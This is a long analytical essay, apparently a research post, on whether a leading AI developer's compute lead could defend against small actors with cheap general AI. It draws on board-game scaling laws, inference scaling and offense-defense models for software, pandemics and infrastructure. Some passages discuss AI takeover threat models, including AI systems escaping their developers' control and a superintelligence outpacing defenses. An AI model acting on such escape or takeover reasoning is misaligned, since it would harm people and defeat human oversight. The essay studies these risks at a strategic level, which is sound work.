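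Defenses last longer if they don't depend on the details of an attack. An air filter can remove a virus that nobody has identified, and a backup generator works whatever caused the power failure. For software, Buterin favors mathematical proofs that a program has no flaws of a given kind, because a smarter attacker can't find a flaw that isn't there. Such a proof doesn't rule out other kinds of flaws, including those that arise when programmers misunderstand what people want the program to do.

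Physical defenses have gaps too. Buterin concedes that his argument about pandemics doesn't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or *mirror life*, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. He thinks neither could kill everyone as suddenly as the weapons in *AI 2027*, so people would have some time to respond.

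## What extra compute buys once the algorithm is efficient

If a frontier developer and a small actor have the same efficient algorithm, the developer can still put its extra compute into training, inference or research experiments. Researchers have measured many of the returns, usually in language models or board games, and nearly all eventually flatten.

### Players with the same algorithm

Board games offer the cleanest comparison because two players can use the same algorithm and differ only in compute. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, where players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. An AlphaZero player has a neural network that suggests moves and a search that looks ahead from them. The search picks better moves than the network would alone, so training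 teaches the network to imitate the search.

Jones used boards from 3×3 to 9×9 cells and networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones capped training compute at about 10¹² FLOP on the smallest board and 10¹⁷ on the largest, which is tiny compared with what language models use, and each run fitted on one gaming GPU. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the players at different stages of training and had them play about 700 million matches against each other. Until the players came close to perfect play, ten times more training compute added about 500 points to their Elo rating, the scale used to rank chess players. Jones's rule of thumb is that a player needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two-thirds of the time.

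These ratings correspond to strength in the Bradley–Terry model, where a player's chance of winning is its share of the two players' combined strength. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength. If the rating rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute C, strength is therefore proportional to C^α for some exponent α. A player with r times its opponent's compute wins with probability

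r^α / (1 + r^α)

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, calculated that Jones's results for Hex imply an exponent of about 1.3. They trained AlphaZero players for the board games Connect Four and Pentago, varying the width of the networks from 4 to 256 neurons. They repeated each training run six times and rated more than 2,000 players. The exponent was 0.55 in both games. They don't know why extra compute helps so much more in Hex. The cause may be the games themselves, or that Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider.

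The two exponents give these win rates, counting a draw as half a win:

| Compute advantage | Connect Four and Pentago (α = 0.55) | Hex (α = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 59% | 71% |
| 10 times | 78% | 95% |
| 100 times | 93% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 times | 97.8% | 99.99% |
| 1,000,000 times | 99.95% | over 99.9999% |

With 1,000 times more compute than a small actor, a leader would lose about one game in 46 at Connect Four but only one in 8,000 at Hex. Whether the small actor's occasional win matters depends on the stakes of each game.

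The bottom row is only an extrapolation from the formula, which stops working near perfect play. In Connect Four, larger networks stopped helping once the strongest players came within 10 Elo points of a perfect program. Harder games leave more room for improvement. The compute needed for perfect play in Hex grows sevenfold with each step in board size, so a 9×9 board takes nearly 120,000 times as much as a 3×3 board. A small actor would therefore catch up early on easy problems and much later on hard ones, as the convergence theorems for bounded measures also imply.

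Jones noticed that a simple game gives the same two-thirds result. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. Perhaps more compute similarly gives a Hex player a larger pool of strategies, and whoever finds the best one wins. Jones treats the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games, and the exponent of 0.55 in Connect Four and Pentago suggests the match isn't general.

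### What board games leave out

Hex, Connect Four and Pentago are perfect-information games, in which both players see the whole position, but a hospital's security staff can't see what an attacker is preparing. Players in these games also have the same moves and the same goal, unlike attackers and defenders. Hidden information and luck can let a weaker player win more often than these formulas imply.

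AlphaZero also has a perfect simulator, so it can play as many practice games as its compute allows, under exactly the same rules as a match. Neumann and Gros contrast this with robotics, where a system has to gather training data through real interactions. In such fields, extra compute adds less experience, and the leader's advantage could be smaller than in Hex.

Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This assumption fails in games like rock-paper-scissors, where a player can be strong against one opponent and weak against another. A leader whose system wins most contests could still be vulnerable to one unusual strategy.

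The games could also understate the leader's advantage. Their rules never change, and perfect play limits how good a player can get. Outside a game, a stronger system might invent a move that its opponent has never considered. Simulated humanoids playing football are a less artificial example. Neumann and Gros calculate from the published ratings that strength grows roughly with the square root of training experience, which is close to their own result for compute.

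### A larger model or longer training

For language models, the returns look worse when researchers measure loss. *The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) uses a formula in which total loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.048. Cutting loss by about a third takes 3,000 times more compute, and a million times more only cuts it roughly in half. The paper reports no new experiments. Its formula has no minimum loss, so it makes the improvement look smaller than the Chinchilla formula does, but returns diminish steeply under both.

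Loss may not reliably predict who wins a contest, though. Neumann and Gros tested their networks on positions from a program that plays perfectly, and found that the networks' error was a poor predictor of growth in playing strength. A leader with only slightly lower loss could still win most of the time.

Larger networks also learned more from the same number of positions. This would help a leader most when it has plenty of compute but little data, for example if its system has to learn from a limited set of laboratory results.

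### Algorithms that favor large budgets

Two developers may benefit differently from the same method. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls an improvement *compute-independent* if it helps about equally at every scale, and *compute-dependent* if it helps little or even hurts at small scale but helps a lot at large scale. The paper measures an improvement by its *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed for the same result. A gain of 2 means half the compute, and a gain below 1 means the method makes training less efficient.

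They estimated gains from published results, then trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million weights:

| Method | Type | Published results | 50 million weights | 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20–50 | – | – |
| Mixture of experts (only part of the network works on each token) | dependent | 7–11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some earlier ones) | dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
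| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings (a way to represent word order) | independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization (keeps the network's internal values stable) | independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, layer normalization and FlashAttention together | independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

FlashAttention, in the last row, rearranges calculations to suit a GPU's memory. It saves time but hardly changes the number of operations.

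A small actor gets the full benefit of the compute-independent methods, and in these experiments the smaller model gained more from them. The evidence for the compute-dependent methods is weaker. Sparse attention and multi-query attention did less harm in the larger model, but neither beat ordinary attention. Sanderson and colleagues also stopped each run after 50,000 of the roughly 600,000 steps in full training, so some of the differences might shrink or reverse with longer training.

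In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues found a clearer case in the switch from LSTMs to transformers. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target loss, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets. If a small actor gained 7.9-fold from the switch and a leader gained 77-fold, the leader's advantage in effective compute would grow nearly tenfold, even though both adopted the same published method.

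Most of the other changes they tested saved less than a factor of two each, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over LSTMs, but the combination delivered only 7.9-fold. They estimate that 88% of the progress they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from two scale-dependent changes: the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data.

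Some apparent progress in algorithms may reflect growing compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer that trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year. The model's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. A small actor that already uses transformers and can't raise its budget would see no yearly progress from this method.

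These results suggest that sharing an algorithm doesn't necessarily equalise developers, and may even increase the leader's advantage. But for anyone to train general AI on a gaming GPU, a brain-like algorithm would have to work very well at small scale. The methods that dominated the history of language models worked poorly at small scale. An algorithm that small actors can use so effectively might gain little from a data center.

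### Longer reasoning on each task

A player can also use compute when choosing a move. Jones varied how many positions the Hex players examined before each move, from 1 to 512, and found that ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more search. If that ratio held across the whole range, searching 512 times as many positions would make up for about 200 times less training compute. But for each player, the benefit of extra search eventually levelled off.

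This trade could help a small actor that needs only a few good decisions, because its system could search far longer on each one than a leader's system could while serving millions of users. But a leader can also use long searches for decisions it considers important, with a better-trained system.

A larger model also uses more compute for each step of reasoning. Neumann and Gros gave Connect Four programs a fixed amount of compute per move, so those with larger networks could examine fewer positions. Playing strength rose with network size up to a point, and the best size was larger when the programs had more compute per move. A leader with a lot of inference compute can therefore make use of a larger model than a small actor could, even if both could afford to train it.

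*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested up to 12 frontier language models on seven sets of tasks in software, mathematics, medicine, expert knowledge and hacking. The models ran with between ten and a thousand times the usual number of tokens. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions, the limit rose from a typical 64,000 tokens to 5 million. The models could submit answers repeatedly and summarise their earlier work when it grew too long.

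Larger budgets substantially improved results on the hacking tasks, FrontierMath, *Humanity's Last Exam* and a set of command-line tasks, but helped less on the other tasks. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. If better models also gain more from running longer, the leader benefits from both its better model and the compute to run it for longer. However, the comparison is between successive models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training compute.

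*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that, across ten leading models, continuing a single attempt for longer eventually stopped improving the results. The study left out methods that shorten the record of earlier work, which may partly explain why McFadyen and colleagues saw gains continue on some tasks. Even so, a leading developer can't assume that a thousand times more thinking will produce a better answer.

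### More copies

Researchers distinguish this kind of sequential work from *parallel scaling*, in which many copies attempt a task independently, as *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) explains. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt at a problem has a 0.1% chance of success, a small actor making ten attempts has a 1% chance of solving it, while a leader making 10,000 attempts with the same model is nearly certain to. If each attempt has a 50% chance, the small actor already has a 99.9% chance of solving the problem with ten attempts, and the leader's extra copies add almost nothing.

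*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept rising as the number of attempts increased across four orders of magnitude. Many attempts by a weaker model could also beat a single attempt by a stronger one, sometimes at lower cost. A small actor can use this to catch up on some tasks, but only by spending on inference, where a leader can outspend it.

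Copies of one model have the same blind spots, so in practice their attempts are not independent. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) cites several studies that found limits when attempts share errors. If a model has no chance of solving 40% of the tasks in some field, a million copies will still fail at those tasks.

Someone also has to recognise the right answer. Suppose a check accepts every right answer but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer that passes. The probability that this answer is right is

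p / [p + (1 − p) · f]

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula, so making more attempts doesn't change how likely an accepted answer is to be right. With f at 1%, an accepted answer is right about half the time if the model is right on 1% of its attempts, and 99% of the time if the model is right on 50% of them.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl et al., 2026) reports this problem in two sets of programming tasks with incomplete tests. Wrong programs from weaker models passed the tests more often, so these models could not match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model, however many times they tried. The best number of attempts was often below ten, because accepting a wrong program carried a penalty. On such tasks, a leader with the stronger model would keep its advantage, but being able to run thousands of copies would hardly matter.

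When attempts can be checked reliably, copies of a model can do more by working together. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 100 copies of a model with 27 billion weights on 12 long tasks, which included writing fast GPU code, proving theorems and developing software exploits. A program could score every attempt. Ten separate teams of ten did better than 100 copies working alone on ten of the tasks. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tested one. Copies working alone did worse on average, and a single large team had only one chance at an unusually good result.

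At equal cost, the small teams also beat a frontier model on half the tasks. This helps a small actor, but a leader could run many more of these teams and give them a better model. How much the extra teams add depends on how widely their results vary. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of ten teams averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million about 4.9. Each tenfold increase in teams adds less than the one before.

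### Faster copies and work that has to wait

Some work has a fixed order. A copy can't repair a fault before another has found it, or analyse an experiment before someone has run it. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among n copies, they finish faster by a factor of

1 / [s + (1 − s)/n]

Under Amdahl's law, the sequential part of a task limits how much extra copies of an AI can speed it up. If 5% of the work is sequential, 100 copies finish about 17 times faster than one copy, and a million copies finish 20 times faster. A leader with a million copies would then be less than 20% faster than a small actor with 100, despite having 10,000 times as many.

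Faster copies can also speed up the sequential part. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes imagines an AI that spends months or years of subjective time learning about cryptocurrency in a single day, which would require thinking roughly 100 to 1,000 times faster than a person. Adding chips speeds up a copy only while they can split up each step of its thinking and exchange results quickly, so a million chips won't make one copy think a million times faster.

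Better software can also increase speed, and everyone can use it once someone publishes it. Sanderson and colleagues report that multi-query attention cut a translation model's time per generated token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds, and that FlashAttention cut the training time of their larger model from 484 to 320 minutes. A small actor with these methods might be faster than a leader without them.

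Physical experiments put a stricter limit on speed. Suppose a project takes a person 90 days of thinking and 30 days of waiting for cells to grow. An AI that thinks ten times faster finishes in 39 days, one 100 times faster in about 31, and one 10,000 times faster still needs about 30. A leader could choose its experiments better or replace some of them with simulations, but to run more physical experiments at once it needs more laboratories, which it would have to buy separately from its GPUs.

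### More research experiments

A leader can also use its compute to look for the next algorithm. Henry Josephson, one of Sanderson's co-authors, argues that this could be a large advantage. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gains in language-model efficiency to compute-dependent advances. These may look useless in small experiments, so developers that can test ideas at larger scale are more likely to recognise them. Gundlach and colleagues likewise warn that some methods might hurt performance at every scale a small group can test and help only at larger scales.

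Tom Davidson objects that researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithms have kept improving even though developers can afford few experiments at the largest scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. This is a reasonable answer for groups with almost no money, but a start-up could rent 300 H100s for about $14,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour. It could match the size of a leading company's small experiments but would test fewer ideas.

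Small experiments vary in how well they predict large ones. Jones's curves from small Hex boards predicted the results on larger boards, and the error fell quickly as the fit included more board sizes. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that a developer can use such curves to plan how much compute it needs for a chosen level of play. Neumann and Gros saw a scaling trend in a toy problem on a desktop computer with four processor cores.

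In 2020, researchers published an influential scaling law for language models that allocated too much compute to larger models and too little to more data, partly because their experiments were small. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the corrected rule from 2022 was worth a factor of 3.7 at the scale of notable models in 2023. The gain was much smaller at smaller scales, so a small actor lost little by following the wrong rule but was also less likely to notice the mistake.

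### Which improvements need a data center

Byrnes's ways for AI to surpass people included more neurons, higher speed, and copies that share what they learn. A comment in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* adds that researchers who understood the brain's algorithm in outline could search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for smaller tricks. With Byrnes's estimates of one GPU and 2 × 10²² FLOP, and at the prices used earlier, a small actor could afford many of these improvements:

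| Improvement | What it requires | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more neurons | 10 times the training compute, or 100 times if the larger network also needs 10 times the experience | $200,000 to $2 million |
| 100 times human speed | at least 100 GPUs per copy, if the work divides perfectly | $4,800 a day |
| 1,000 copies | 1,000 GPUs | $1.4 million a month |
| A million copies | a million GPUs | $1.4 billion a month |
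| Sharing what one copy learns | a way to transfer what it learned to the others | little compute |
| Tricks from neuroscience | researchers, or AGIs, who can find and test them | depends on the experiments |

Only the million copies clearly need a frontier developer's hardware. A start-up could pay for a larger brain, run an AI at high speed for short periods, or employ a thousand copies at human speed. It couldn't do all three at once for long, because the compute requirements multiply. A thousand copies with ten times as many neurons, each running 100 times faster than a person, would take at least a million GPUs.

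Greenblatt thinks early systems might need 1,000 times more training compute. If so, training the version with ten times more neurons would cost $200 million to $2 billion, which few besides frontier developers could afford.

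## How large a lead defense needs

The lead a defender needs depends on the kind of contest and on how much effort each side puts in. A slightly better chess program wins slightly more games, but a hospital that repels 99 out of 100 attacks may still lose its patient records in the one that succeeds.

### When both sides invest more

The *offense-defense balance* is how hard it is to attack successfully compared with how hard it is to prevent or absorb an attack. Military writers have sometimes expressed it as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars of offense to overcome one dollar of defense. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the balance can shift when both sides invest more, even if neither outpaces the other.

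If a country builds a wall along only half of its border, an attacker can go around it, so paying for the other half much more than doubles the wall's value. France had not extended the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and the German plan in 1940 took advantage of the gap.

Ground troops follow a similar pattern. A common rule of thumb is that an attacker needs about three times as many troops as the defender at one point to break through there. When both armies are small, the defender can't guard the whole front, so the attacker can concentrate its troops at a weak point. But only so many soldiers can fight effectively in one place. Once the defender has enough troops to fill the front, the attacker can't build up a three-to-one advantage anywhere.

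Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for *zero-days*, software flaws that the attacker knows about but the defender doesn't. Suppose a system has N flaws, and the attacker and defender search at random with enough effort to find A and D of them. As long as neither number exceeds N, the attacker will on average have

zero-days = A · (N − D) / N

For a system with 1,000 flaws, the formula gives these numbers of zero-days:

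| Share of flaws the defender has found | Equal effort | Defender searches 10 times as hard | Defender searches 100 times as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 250 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attacker has the most zero-days when the defender has found half the flaws. If the defender always searches k times as hard as the attacker, the attacker has at most N/(4k) zero-days, where N is the total number of flaws. To keep that maximum below one, the defender needs more than 250 times the attacker's effort if there are 1,000 flaws, and more than 250,000 times if there are a million.

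In this model, a better search tool has the same effect as more effort by everyone who has it. Cheap general AI would therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, provided that defenders eventually find flaws faster than programmers add new ones. They may not reach that point for some time. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that attackers already have more flaws available than they can exploit. It also cites the researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to increase the number and complexity of products that need defending, though it may help people design them with fewer flaws.

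The model assumes that the attacker and defender find flaws independently. AI tools may find the same flaws more often than human researchers do, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favors the defender, who is then more likely to have fixed a flaw before the attacker finds it. If everyone trained general AI with the same published algorithm, the overlap could be large.

More investment doesn't favor the defender in every field. In a standard model of a missile attack on a ship, A missiles face D interceptors, each interceptor hits its target with probability P, and a missile that gets through hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

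hits = Q · A · (1 − P)^(D/A)

With two interceptors per missile, P at 80% and Q at 100%, 4% of the missiles hit on average. That means 0.4 hits from 10 missiles but 40 hits from 1,000. To hold 1,000 missiles to 0.4 hits, the defender would need nearly five interceptors per missile. It probably can't build a solid wall of interceptors, because they would interfere with one another. Drones can hover and coordinate, so a large defensive swarm might fill the air around a target, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

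### One attempt and ten thousand attempts

Andrea Miotti's point that a defender has to be lucky every time can also be put in numbers. Suppose a defender is R times as strong as an attacker, and the attacker wins a single attempt with probability 1/(1 + R). This is an original illustration that borrows the formula for strength in board games, and nobody has fitted it to real attacks. If n attackers each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is

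1 − [R/(1 + R)]ⁿ

To hold this total risk to 10%, the defender needs the following advantages:

| Attempts | Required strength R | Compute advantage if strength is proportional to compute | Compute advantage if strength grows with the square root of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 10 | 94 | 94 | 8,900 |
| 100 | 950 | 950 | 900,000 |
| 10,000 | 95,000 | 95,000 | 9 billion |

Strength grows roughly with the square root of compute in Connect Four and Pentago, and closer to proportionally in Hex. A leader with a million times each attacker's compute could face about 105,000 attempts before the total risk of one succeeding reached 10% if strength is proportional to compute, but only about 105 if it follows the square root. With a thousand times the compute, the limits are about 105 and 3 attempts.

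These figures assume that the defender can use all its compute against every attempt. That is reasonable if one piece of work, such as a repair to a widely used program, protects everyone. But if the defender has to respond to 10,000 separate attacks at the same time, it must divide its compute among them. A leader with 1,000 times the compute of each of 10,000 groups has only a tenth of their combined compute.

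### What makes the defender's job easier

Most attacks take several steps. As *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains, attackers may need only one critical flaw to get in, but they commonly have to do several more things to complete the attack, and defenders can detect them at each one. If an attacker has to win a separate contest at every step, and any failure ends the attempt, the required advantage falls quickly. For 10,000 attempts and a total risk of 10%, it becomes:

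| Steps in the attack | Required strength R | Compute advantage if strength grows with the square root of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000 | 9 billion |
| 2 | 307 | 94,000 |
| 3 | 45 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 9 | 79 |

When attacks take five steps, the defender needs no larger an advantage than it would against a single one-step attempt. This is probably the best reply to the claim that attackers need to get lucky only once. However, it works only if someone is watching each step, because an attacker who can fail unnoticed can retry every step many times.

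Attempts may also resemble one another. If 10,000 groups run similar systems that suggest the same 100 plans, the risk is closer to that of 100 independent attempts, and R falls from 95,000 to about 950. But a plan that works for one group is likely to work for the others that choose it, so successful attacks would come in clusters.

Defenders can break up these clusters if they learn from the first attack. At R = 99, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, so 10,000 attempts lead to about 100 successes. If those attacks rely on only 20 flaws, and defenders repair each flaw everywhere after its first use, only 20 attacks succeed. A country could recover from 20 break-ins at hospitals, but learning from the first attack helps little if that attack causes a pandemic.

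A defender that can identify attackers can also deter them by threatening to retaliate. Deterring 90% of attackers reduces the required R about tenfold. Even states, which have a lot to lose, can fare badly when they rely on deterrence. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* finds that states are worst off when attackers have an intermediate advantage, because states then need large arsenals to keep the peace and fight large wars when deterrence fails.

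A company needs legal authority to disable someone else's computers, and governments defending against AI face legal limits too. In *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin point out that an AI police force could act only within its territory and after someone had broken the law, and that an AI army acting abroad could start a war. A hostile AI could ignore such limits. But a lawful defender can draw on public money, staff and the cooperation of the authorities, which may help it more than ignoring the law helps the hostile AI.

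### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The number of attempts a defender must stop also depends on how much damage each one does. In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that a small team of semi-skilled people could build a crude nuclear bomb in a year. In that case, terrorism would become more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a biological agent that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. In the simple model, a defender that can tolerate 100 successes out of 10,000 attempts needs R = 99, while one that can hardly risk a single success needs R = 95,000.

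Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He thinks the world is exposed because states can't reliably stop individuals from secretly doing something illegal, no institution reliably solves global problems, and some people, whom he calls the *apocalyptic residual*, would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

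He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual and can't be deterred. Among eight billion people, that would be over 8,000, close to the 10,000 attempts in the model. But this many people would attack only if nearly everyone had the technology. If 10,000 groups of ten people could train general AI and their members were typical of humanity, there would be about a 10% chance that they included even one such person. The chance could be much higher, because people who want destruction may seek out the technology. AI systems that escape their developers' control would also add attempts that no person intended.

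Reducing the number of attackers may help less than the model implies. In the model, halving the number of attempts roughly halves the required R, but Bostrom expects that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether a new technology would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, so the number of attackers needed for a catastrophe is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. If that uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, a factor of two is only 5–10% of the range.

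Bostrom thinks that a general ability to survive such inventions would require extremely effective policing. He imagines everyone wearing a device that sends video and sound to AI systems, which alert officers to suspicious behavior. A large compute advantage would help to run such a system. The system might detect someone growing a pathogen more easily than someone training an AI at home, because training an AI looks much like ordinary computer use.

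The obvious objection is that whoever runs or takes over this system gains enormous power over everyone else. Bostrom acknowledges very serious potential downsides but mostly leaves them aside in the paper. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* stresses that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a biotechnology exists that lets a single malicious person cause a pandemic that kills billions. Bostrom favors speeding up protective technologies so they arrive before the dangers they protect against. If good protection came first, a leader wouldn't have to watch everyone. But he warns that in some fields destruction may keep the advantage however far technology advances.

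### Software

A defender with a better AI system should have an advantage in software, because it can find a flaw first and fix it permanently. But a fix protects only the machines that receive it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, contrast Chrome, which gets frequent updates, with the systems that run power grids and water supplies. These systems can go unpatched for years or decades because they must run without interruption, depend on other old programs, or come from companies that no longer exist.

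Defenders need much more time when machines are slow to install repairs. Suppose a leader finds and repairs a flaw six months before any small actor discovers it. If the number of machines without the repair halves every week, almost none are vulnerable after six months. If it halves every two years, 84% are still vulnerable after six months, and it takes more than 13 years to get below 1%. In the slower case, a better system for finding flaws would hardly change the outcome.

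Attackers can also learn about a flaw when its repair becomes public. *International AI Safety Report 2025* says the time available to fix a flaw after its disclosure has already shrunk to days in some cases. A leader could therefore lose its head start on a flaw by announcing the repair, unless it first arranged for the most important users to install it.

Someone also has to write and check the repair. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that as AI makes it cheaper to find flaws, the bottleneck moves to confirming reports, deciding which are urgent, and producing and releasing repairs. This affects open-source projects most, because AI can send them reports much faster than people can, while their funding and staff stay the same. In a competition run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, one AI system identified 77% of the planted flaws but patched only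 61%. A leader with spare compute could help by sending tested repairs instead of reports.

Defenders in critical industries also need to know that an AI tool won't break anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the lack of standard quality checks makes it hard for them to adopt such tools, whereas attackers can use whatever works. For example, a faulty software fix could shut down a power station, but an attacker whose program fails loses only some time.

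Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that attackers have a strong advantage against critical infrastructure. Their conclusion fits existing systems well, but a sufficiently capable AI might be able to rewrite old programs whose original developers are no longer available to help. Operators can also disconnect machines they can't repair. Both measures would reduce the attackers' advantage if they were completed in time.

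### Biology

A better AI can design a vaccine faster, but somebody still has to make it and deliver it to billions of people. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a pathogen multiplies while they do so. Suppose an attacker infects 100 people, infections double every five days, and they stop only once everyone has the vaccine:

| Time to design the vaccine | Time to make and distribute it | Infections by then |
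|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 100 days | 6.7 billion |
| 1 day | 100 days | 120 million |
| 1 day | 30 days | 7,400 |

The numbers are invented, and a real outbreak would slow down as people stayed at home or became immune. Still, a better AI can help a lot, since saving 29 days of design in this example reduces infections more than 50-fold. But once design takes a day, an even better system can save at most one more day, and any further improvement has to come from faster production and delivery.

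Barten and Martin think biology currently favors attackers strongly, though they call all their estimates speculative. They mention that vaccines that spread from person to person might get around slow distribution. It is doubtful whether governments or the public would accept these vaccines, because people would receive them without consenting. Defenders can also try to prevent the attack. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA to order, so that nobody else would need to own DNA synthesis machines.

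Air filters and protective equipment can slow an outbreak without a cure, which Hendrycks and colleagues rightly warn may come too late. If measures already in place made infections double every ten days instead of every five, the number of infections in the middle row of the table would fall from 120 million to about 110,000. A leader would gain more from starting on such measures early than from further improving its biology models.

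### Persuasion and physical infrastructure

A more persuasive AI helps a defender only if it reaches the people the attacker is trying to persuade. A small actor's AI can contact people who have never used the leader's system, so even a much more persuasive defender may have no effect on them. Barten and Martin are unsure whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in persuasion. They don't know whether AI can overcome strong convictions, or whether an AI adviser could reliably warn people about manipulation.

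An attacker also doesn't need to persuade most people. If 1% of employees would fall for a message, an attacker who writes to all 1,000 employees of a company is nearly certain to find one. Suppose instead that the company divides its staff into 500 pairs and requires both members of a pair to approve any dangerous action. If they judge independently, the chance that both fall for the message is one in 10,000 for each pair, and about 5% for the whole company. This protection requires no AI, but a capable attacker might weaken it by imitating one colleague to persuade the other.

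Attacks on physical infrastructure often begin with software but can cause damage that software can't repair. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an attacker who hacks digital thermostats to switch them on and off every few minutes. The resulting power surges could burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. A leader's system might detect the attack within seconds, but if it didn't, only spare transformers would bring the power back quickly.

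For weapons such as drones and missiles, quantity matters as well as quality. A leader with a better control program still needs enough drones near the target, and more computing power doesn't supply them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American attempt during the Cold War to build a shield against nuclear missiles, which failed despite great investment. The example is a good warning about missile defense but is less relevant to software, where a defender can remove the flaw instead of having to intercept every attack.

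### What the lead has to consist of

A developer can be ahead because its systems are better, because it runs more of them, or because people have already installed the defenses. The mix differs between fields:

| Field | What better systems do | What more systems do | What people have to install beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | find flaws that others miss and write reliable repairs | check more programs and watch more networks | updates, and replacements for machines nobody can update |
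| Biology | design tests and treatments sooner | examine more designs, as far as laboratories can test them | air filters, protective equipment, and factories with spare capacity |
| Persuasion | recognise new kinds of manipulation | give each person an adviser | approval rules, and advisers that people already trust |
| Physical infrastructure | detect attacks and coordinate the response | control more sensors and drones, if someone has built them | spare parts, manual controls, and the sensors and drones themselves |

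A lead in one field doesn't make up for a weakness in another. Barten and Martin call this the *single domain theorem*. If attackers can win in any field that is enough for a takeover, the entire defense fails. For example, if software and biology each carry an independent 10% risk of catastrophe, the total risk is 19%, and a perfect defense of software only reduces it to 10%. The theorem is true almost by definition. It is harder to determine which fields are enough on their own, since an attacker who breaks into many computers may still need weapons, money or people to do lasting harm.

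In a comment on the essay, Seth Herd argues that such defenses could work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that invents strategies beyond human ability, so they would add only months or years of safety. That may be true of defenses against familiar attacks. But a leader whose own system was superintelligent could keep adding new defenses, provided people had already built the factories, sensors and update systems it would need to deploy them.

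## How long leads last, and what defenders have done with them

Defenders need time to update old machines and build spare factories, so a leader's head start has to last long enough for them to finish. Cheap general AI doesn't exist, so nobody can measure how long that head start would last. The closest evidence is how long open-weight language models take to match the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. In tests from 2025 and 2026, they took roughly three to ten months. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to give defenders a head start by letting selected organisations use models that were unusually good at hacking while withholding those abilities from everyone else.

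### General capability

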